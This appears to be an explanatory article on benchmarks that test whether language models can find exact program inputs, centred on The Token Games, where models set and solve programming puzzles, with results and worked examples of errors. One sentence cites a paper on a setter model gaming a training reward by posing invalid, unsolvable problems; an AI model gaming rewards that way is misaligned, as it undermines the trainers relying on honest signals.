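The three-line program also shows why code coverage is only indirect evidence of whether a tool can find exact inputs. With a = 10 and b = 0, all three lines run but the program returns "missed", so a tool could reach 100% line coverage without ever finding two numbers that return "found".

One of the library functions Chen and colleagues tested checks French social security numbers, whose last two digits depend on the remainder when the other digits are divided by 97. Concolixir covered 47.7% of the lines, compared with 35.4% for the solver alone. But a line that compares the last two digits with the correct ones also runs for invalid numbers, so the percentages don't show whether either method produced a valid number.

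Covering execution paths is a stricter test than covering lines of code. With o3-mini, PALM covered 24% more paths than a direct request did, but slightly fewer lines. Path coverage still counts a condition that half of all inputs meet the same as one that only a single input meets.

Xu and colleagues proposed logic bombs partly because coverage depends heavily on the programs tested and doesn't show which difficulty stopped a tool. A logic bomb is closer to an exact-input problem, since a tool succeeds only if it meets the condition. But many of the conditions are easy to meet by trial and error. In nine of the 12 samples they print, only the first character of the input matters, so there are at most 256 candidates. These programs are meant to test whether a tool can reason about a type of code, but a tool that can't may still succeed by trying every character.

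*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of what models can do without a solver. The researchers ran solutions to LeetCode programming problems on example inputs and recorded 509 complete execution paths, which averaged 233 statements, including 103 decisions. A model was shown each path and had to find an input that would reproduce it. The researchers then ran the proposed input and counted any difference from the original path as a failure. The best models succeeded on more than 65% of the paths.

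This is a good result for such long routes, although many of the 103 decisions come from loops that apply the same test to each item in a list, and several different inputs may follow the same route. Every route came from a real run, so the models never had to recognise an impossible one. The example inputs also appear in LeetCode's public problem descriptions, so a model may have remembered some of them from its training text instead of working them out from the route.

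## Puzzles that models set for one another

Problems that models write for one another are less likely than the LeetCode inputs to be in the models' training text. But no person has looked at these problems, so a test that uses them needs a way to check the answers. A format from 2021 allows this to be done automatically.

### Programming puzzles

A *programming puzzle* is an exact-input problem in which the required result is always True. The mod-97 example fits in two lines:

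```
def puzzle(x):
    return 20 < x < 97 and (x*x + 6) % 97 == 42
```

Schuster and colleagues collected 397 such problems under the name P3. In one of the easiest, the program reverses the input string, adds "world" to the end and checks whether the result is "Hello world". The answer is " olleH", and the leading space is required. Another problem is the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. The input is a list of moves, and the program checks that each move is legal and that all the disks end up on the third tower. The hardest are open problems in mathematics and computer science.

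OpenAI's model Codex solved 18.3% of the problems with one attempt and 79.8% with 1,000. It found inputs for 38 of the 39 problems that required only undoing a simple operation, but for only four of the 23 classic puzzles and one of the five chess problems. Schuster and colleagues gave 30 easier puzzles to 21 programmers, allowing six minutes per puzzle. The programmers solved 24.6 on average, and those with less than three years of Python experience solved 22.9. Codex needed about 1,000 attempts per puzzle to match the less experienced group.

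These figures are now out of date, and a fixed public collection of puzzles becomes less useful as models improve and its answers spread. Henniger and Poesia kept the format but had the models supply the puzzles. They took the idea from 16th-century Italy, where mathematicians such as Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set problems for each other in public contests.

### The rules of a duel

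In *The Token Games*, two models take turns as setter and solver. Each round has up to three steps:

1. The setter writes a puzzle and its own answer. It can reason at length first, and the opponent doesn't see that reasoning.
2. A program runs the puzzle on the setter's answer. If the result isn't True, the opponent gets a point and the round ends.
3. Otherwise the opponent sees the code and proposes an input. If the input fails, the setter gets a point. If it works, nobody does.

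Both models also see the puzzles and outcomes of earlier rounds, so a setter can adjust the difficulty.

The second step keeps the setter from earning rewards with invalid or incomplete problems, which look hard only because they have no right answer. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes how a setter can do this in training if it earns a reward whenever the solver fails and nothing checks the problem.

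The prompts don't offer the models any tools. Henniger and Poesia don't explicitly say that tools were off, but the setters' mistakes suggest they were, because running Python would have immediately revealed many of those mistakes. The duels therefore seem to test models that can write steps but can't execute code, with one exception for the form of the final answer.

### Results of 918 duels

The larger version of the tournament had 18 models and 918 duels. In 28.2% of proposals, the setter's own answer failed. Opponents solved 77.4% of the valid puzzles. Setters therefore gained a point in only about 16% of rounds and lost one through their own mistakes nearly twice as often.

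GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of the valid puzzles it received, and GPT-4o solved 20.8%. The two models differ in age and training, but GPT-5.4 also wrote far more, producing 26.1 million output tokens over the whole tournament compared with less than half a million for GPT-4o.

GPT-5.5 took part at two levels of reasoning effort, which allows a fairer comparison. Its own answer failed for 9.7% of the puzzles it proposed at high effort and 66.4% at low effort, when it wrote about an eighth as much. A model that reasons less could avoid penalties by setting simpler puzzles, but GPT-5.5 evidently didn't simplify them enough.

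The first version of the tournament, with ten older models and 90 duels, shows how differently setters can fail. Each model made 90 proposals:

| Model | Opponents' valid puzzles solved | Own answer failed | Own valid puzzles that beat the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 100.0% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.2% | 32.2% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9% | 12.2% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 90.0% | 11.1% |
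| GPT-5.2 | 52.6% | 97.8% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was cautious and mostly set puzzles its opponents could solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 (at its default reasoning setting) tried to set puzzles that were far too hard. They produced only nine and two valid puzzles respectively, so their figures in the last column mean little.

Setters also tried to set harder puzzles as a duel went on. Their own answers failed in 24.4% of first rounds and 41.1% of tenth rounds, with a peak of 52.2% in the fourth. The valid puzzles got somewhat harder too. When GPT-5 mini later tried them all, it solved 86.8% of those from first rounds and 77.4% of those from tenth rounds.

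### Choosing the answer first

A setter doesn't have to solve its own puzzle. To write the mod-97 example, it could pick 91, calculate that 91² + 6 leaves a remainder of 42, and require that result. The setter only has to evaluate the expression, while the opponent has to work backwards from 42. *ASP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, uses the same method for many of its hard problems, under the name "planted solutions". The researchers fixed a solution first and built the constraints around it, which guarantees that a solution exists.

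In the first tournament, GPT-5.2 Pro set a puzzle whose answer was the 12-character text "K3ySt0n3_42!". Computers store each character as a number, and the puzzle runs these numbers through a mixing function and then tests them against 13 further conditions. For example, the numbers must add up to 885, and the ninth, tenth and eleventh must add up to 197. A setter who already has the text can calculate each required value directly, but a solver must find characters that each satisfy several conditions at once.

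Claude Opus 4.5 answered "K34Y_.n~BBA!". This has the right first and last characters, and the codes of its ninth, tenth and eleventh characters add up to 197. It also meets three more of the conditions that involve only a few characters. But its character codes total 874 instead of 885, so the conditions that link all the characters rule it out.

In a puzzle from the larger tournament, GPT-5.4 hid a factoring problem in six lines of code. The intended answer was the prime 2^127 − 1, which is easy to write down and multiply by another number. Grok 4.20 proposed a different number, more than 70 digits long, and failed.

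Encryption is the extreme case of a puzzle that is easier to set than to solve. Anyone with the secret key can produce a message and its encrypted form. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses decryption as an example of a task that a model without the key can't do better than chance, unless it can break the encryption.

A setter that wins a round may be no better than its opponent at finding inputs. Henniger and Poesia tested this by giving setters their own valid puzzles again without their notes. On 5% of the valid puzzles, both the opponent and the setter on its second try failed. Opponents had failed on 22.6%, so setters found a valid input again for roughly 78% of the puzzles their opponents had failed. Most of the setters' wins therefore came from puzzles they could also solve from the code alone.

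GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of its own puzzles on a second attempt, well below its 98.9% on other models' puzzles. Models compete only on puzzles set by other models, so the models that set the best puzzles don't have to solve some of the hardest ones. This makes the models' solving rates slightly harder to compare.

### How setters get their own puzzles wrong

Forward evaluation is easier than inversion, but it still has to be exact. Gemini 3.1 Pro based a puzzle on an equation that Pierre de Fermat had set as a challenge in 1657:

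u² − 61v² = 1,

where u and v are positive whole numbers. The smallest solution is u = 1,766,319,049 and v = 226,153,980. The puzzle also required v to be greater than 10^17, which rules this solution out and makes the solver find a later one.

There is a standard way to do this. The equation can be written as (u + v√61)(u − v√61) = 1. Squaring both sides leaves 1 on the right and turns the first factor into

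(u + v√61)² = (u² + 61v²) + 2uv√61.

The next solution is therefore u₂ = u² + 61v², which equals 2u² − 1, and v₂ = 2uv. According to Henniger and Poesia, Gemini recalled the theory correctly and then made a mistake in multiplying the large numbers:

| | u₂ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answer | 6,239,781,660,251,608,001 | 798,920,404,068,305,040 |
| Correct values | 6,239,765,965,720,528,801 | 798,920,165,762,330,040 |

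Gemini's u₂ and v₂ both have the right length. The first five and last two digits of u₂ are correct, as are the first six and last three of v₂, but most of the digits in between are wrong. Errors there are unsurprising, because the middle digits are the hardest part of a long multiplication.

Gemini's u₂ is too large by less than three parts in a million, which would be excellent for an estimate, but the error makes the left side of the equation about 1.7 × 10^32 instead of 1. The last three digits are enough to show the mistake. Gemini's u² ends in 001 and its 61v² ends in 600, so the difference ends in 401 rather than 001.

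DeepSeek-V3.2 failed with much smaller numbers. Its puzzle imitates RSA, an encryption method that raises numbers to a power and keeps the remainder. The input x had to satisfy

x⁵ mod 1,022,117 = 754,241,

and DeepSeek gave 123,456 as its answer. Three multiplications are enough to check this. The square of 123,456 leaves a remainder of 597,349, squaring that leaves 694,633, and multiplying by 123,456 once more leaves 995,348. The puzzle does have a solution, since x = 394,033 leaves exactly 754,241. But the rules test the setter's answer, so DeepSeek lost the round before its opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could try.

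The 28.2% of failed proposals therefore include solvable puzzles as well as impossible ones. In one impossible puzzle, Grok 4.20 required an x that equals 0 and makes 1/x negative. Grok's answer was −0.0, or negative zero, which computers can store. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, 1 divided by −0.0 is minus infinity, but Python treats any division by zero as an error, so no input works.

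Models can make mistakes in recall as well as in arithmetic. GPT-5.5 built a mathematically sound puzzle on an elliptic curve, a structure used in cryptography, but got one digit wrong in a 64-digit constant it wrote from memory.

Hash conditions are especially risky for a setter without tools, because it has to produce a digest that it can't easily calculate. In the first tournament, GPT-5.2 chose the text "hard-to-guess-42" and wrote what was supposed to be a disguised form of the text's SHA-256 digest. With the disguise removed, the target has 128 hexadecimal digits, twice as many as a SHA-256 digest, so no text could match it. The puzzle also allows exactly one hyphen, and GPT-5.2's answer has three.

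### How solvers find an input, or just miss

Some puzzles are easier than they look. In one from the first tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 asked for six letters whose positions in the alphabet multiply to a number that leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. Its own answer was "Aaabcg", where 2 × 3 × 7 = 42. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found "Aaaafg", where 6 × 7 = 42. Both models kept the product below 97, so neither had to calculate a remainder.

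A setter may also overlook an easy answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another RSA-style puzzle in which the input had to stay the same when raised to a power and reduced to a remainder. The intended answer was 233,341,700,023, which takes some number theory to find. GPT-5.5 answered 1, which works for any power. The program accepted it, and the round ended in a draw.

Other answers fail on a single condition. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a puzzle whose answer is an eight-digit number that is divisible by 99, contains exactly two zeros, and has digits that add up to 36. The first and last digits must be equal, and the two middle digits must multiply to 35. Finally, multiplying each digit by its position and combining the eight results with XOR, an operation that compares numbers bit by bit, must give 52. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer, 40757904, meets every condition except the last, where the result is 48.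 The intended answer was 50075685.

Claude Opus 4.8 lost one round even though it had worked out the intended answer, because it put the answer between backticks, the marks that set off code in formatted text. In another puzzle, the input had to consist only of letters and produce itself when run as Python code. The variable x already held the input when the code ran, so the answer was "x". GPT-4o answered "validnamehere" and added a garbled explanation.

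### Remembering instead of searching

GPT-5.5 based one puzzle on the first block of the Bitcoin blockchain. The nonce is the number that Bitcoin's software keeps changing until a block's digest is low enough. The puzzle gives the rest of that block's header in hexadecimal and asks for the nonce that produces the block's published digest when SHA-256 is applied twice. There are 2^32 possible nonces, about 4.3 billion, and because of the avalanche effect a wrong one gives no hint of the right one. A program that counted up from zero would need more than two billion attempts.

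Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered 2,083,236,893. It did not need to search, because this nonce is well known in the history of Bitcoin and the model had memorised it. GPT-5.5 must also have memorised the header, digest and nonce correctly, or its proposal would have failed. Henniger and Poesia consider such puzzles a poor strategy, since an opponent may have memorised the same constants.

Another of GPT-5.5's puzzles requires both recall and calculation. The input is a whole number that is a product of powers of the first 24 primes. The exponents stand for letters, and shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet gives a text that must produce a given digest. That digest comes from a published example for testing password software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the example, recalled its text, and then reversed the letter shift and the encoding.

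This puzzle may help to explain a result that would otherwise be surprising. Henniger and Poesia had three models attempt the valid puzzles from all the duels, and success depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Puzzles solved by the three models |
|---|---|
| HMAC, a hash that also uses a secret key | 36% |
| Cryptography | 45% |
| Manipulating digits | 94% |

Models may have reached the 36% success rate without being able to reverse a keyed hash. A setter without tools can hardly calculate an HMAC digest, so many of the valid HMAC puzzles probably use published digests that other models also remember. A puzzle may also limit the input to a few candidates or contain a shortcut. The figures don't show how often each of these explains a correct answer.

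Digit puzzles are easier to set and to solve by ordinary reasoning. In one from the first tournament, the solver had to find a five-digit number whose reversal is four times as large. The answer is 21978, since 4 × 21978 = 87912. A solver can work this out one digit at a time, but the number is well known, so a model might also remember it.

Because the setters choose the topics, these percentages describe only the puzzles that models managed to set, which may not represent each topic well. If a setter writes a wrong digest, the puzzle never reaches an opponent. Hash puzzles with unfamiliar inputs are therefore likely to drop out, leaving those with famous inputs.

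### When Python does the arithmetic

The tournament accepts a final answer written as a number, text, or a Python expression, which the interpreter evaluates before running the puzzle. In the password puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its answer as a product of 24 powers, beginning 2\*\*99 \* 3\*\*110. Sonnet had to get the exponents right, and Python did the multiplication. Henniger and Poesia describe the result as a 200-digit integer, but it has more than 3,000 digits.

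A puzzle by Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much this can help a setter. It asked for a number between 10^18 and 10^60 that is both a perfect square and a triangular number, meaning a sum of the form 1 + 2 + 3 + … + n. One small example is 36, which is 6² and also the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8. Starting with 0 and 1, one can find each such number from the two before it:

next = 34 × (latest) − (the one before) + 2.

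This gives 36, then 1,225, then 41,616 and so on. Opus submitted an expression that applies the rule 20 times, so it never had to write out the 30-digit result. GPT-5.4 solved the puzzle by writing out the smallest of these numbers in the range, 2,507,180,834,294,496,361.

Opus's puzzle and Gemini's Fermat puzzle require much the same mathematics. Gemini wrote out the digits of its answer and lost, while Opus submitted an expression for Python to evaluate. A model's score can therefore depend on whether it submits an expression instead of digits. An expression could even contain a loop that tests candidates, which would make the duel similar to a test with code execution.

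If the models had full access to tools, the duels would measure something different. *Codoku* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, objects that in earlier tests of program reasoning, an agent can run the given program instead of reasoning about it. In The Token Games, a setter with Python would have caught the mistakes in the Fermat and RSA puzzles immediately, and a solver could have tried every input to the smaller ones. Setters could also have written real hash puzzles with fresh inputs, and running code would often have been little help in solving them.

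In ordinary mathematics, tools seem to matter less. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write mathematics problems for one another. Among four of the strongest, letting solvers run code reduced errors on the hardest set of problems only from 25.0% to 21.1%. The researchers explain that the models that wrote this set could not run code, so their problems mostly required insight rather than heavy calculation. But the error rate was about the same, 21.8%, when the problem writers could run code too.

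MathDuels also lacks the simple check that makes programming puzzles attractive, because no program can decide whether a newly written mathematics problem is sound. Whenever a solver disagrees with the setter's answer, GPT-5.4 judges the problem and picks the correct answer. It rejected 11 of 570 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the judging on 414 problems, and its decisions to keep or exclude a problem matched GPT-5.4's 97.5% of the time.

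### Setting and solving as separate skills

In the first version of The Token Games, models that solved more puzzles also tended to win more rounds as setters, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The connection was looser in MathDuels, where GPT-5.4 was the best solver but Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best setter. Opponents solved an average of 62.9% of Gemini's problems. Most models struggled to write hard problems, and about 39% of the valid problems were solved by every opponent.

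A setter in The Token Games can win with a long list of conditions around a hidden answer, as long as it calculates each one correctly. In MathDuels, the answer is a single mathematical expression, and in the most successful problems the key idea was hard to spot. Xu and colleagues give the example of a two-sentence question about colouring the corners of a 12-sided figure, which 11 of the 19 models solved. A topology question by the same setter, GPT-5.2, looked far more advanced, but 17 models solved it because the standard method was easy to recognise.

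The newest models in The Token Games are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so its results don't cover the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 generations. GPT-5.4 already solved nearly every puzzle its opponents set, which leaves newer models little room to do better against the same opponents. Newer models could make the contest harder by setting better puzzles, as happened in MathDuels. At least one of the three best earlier solvers in MathDuels failed on 27.6% of the problems from the two newest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 8.0% of the problems from the other models.
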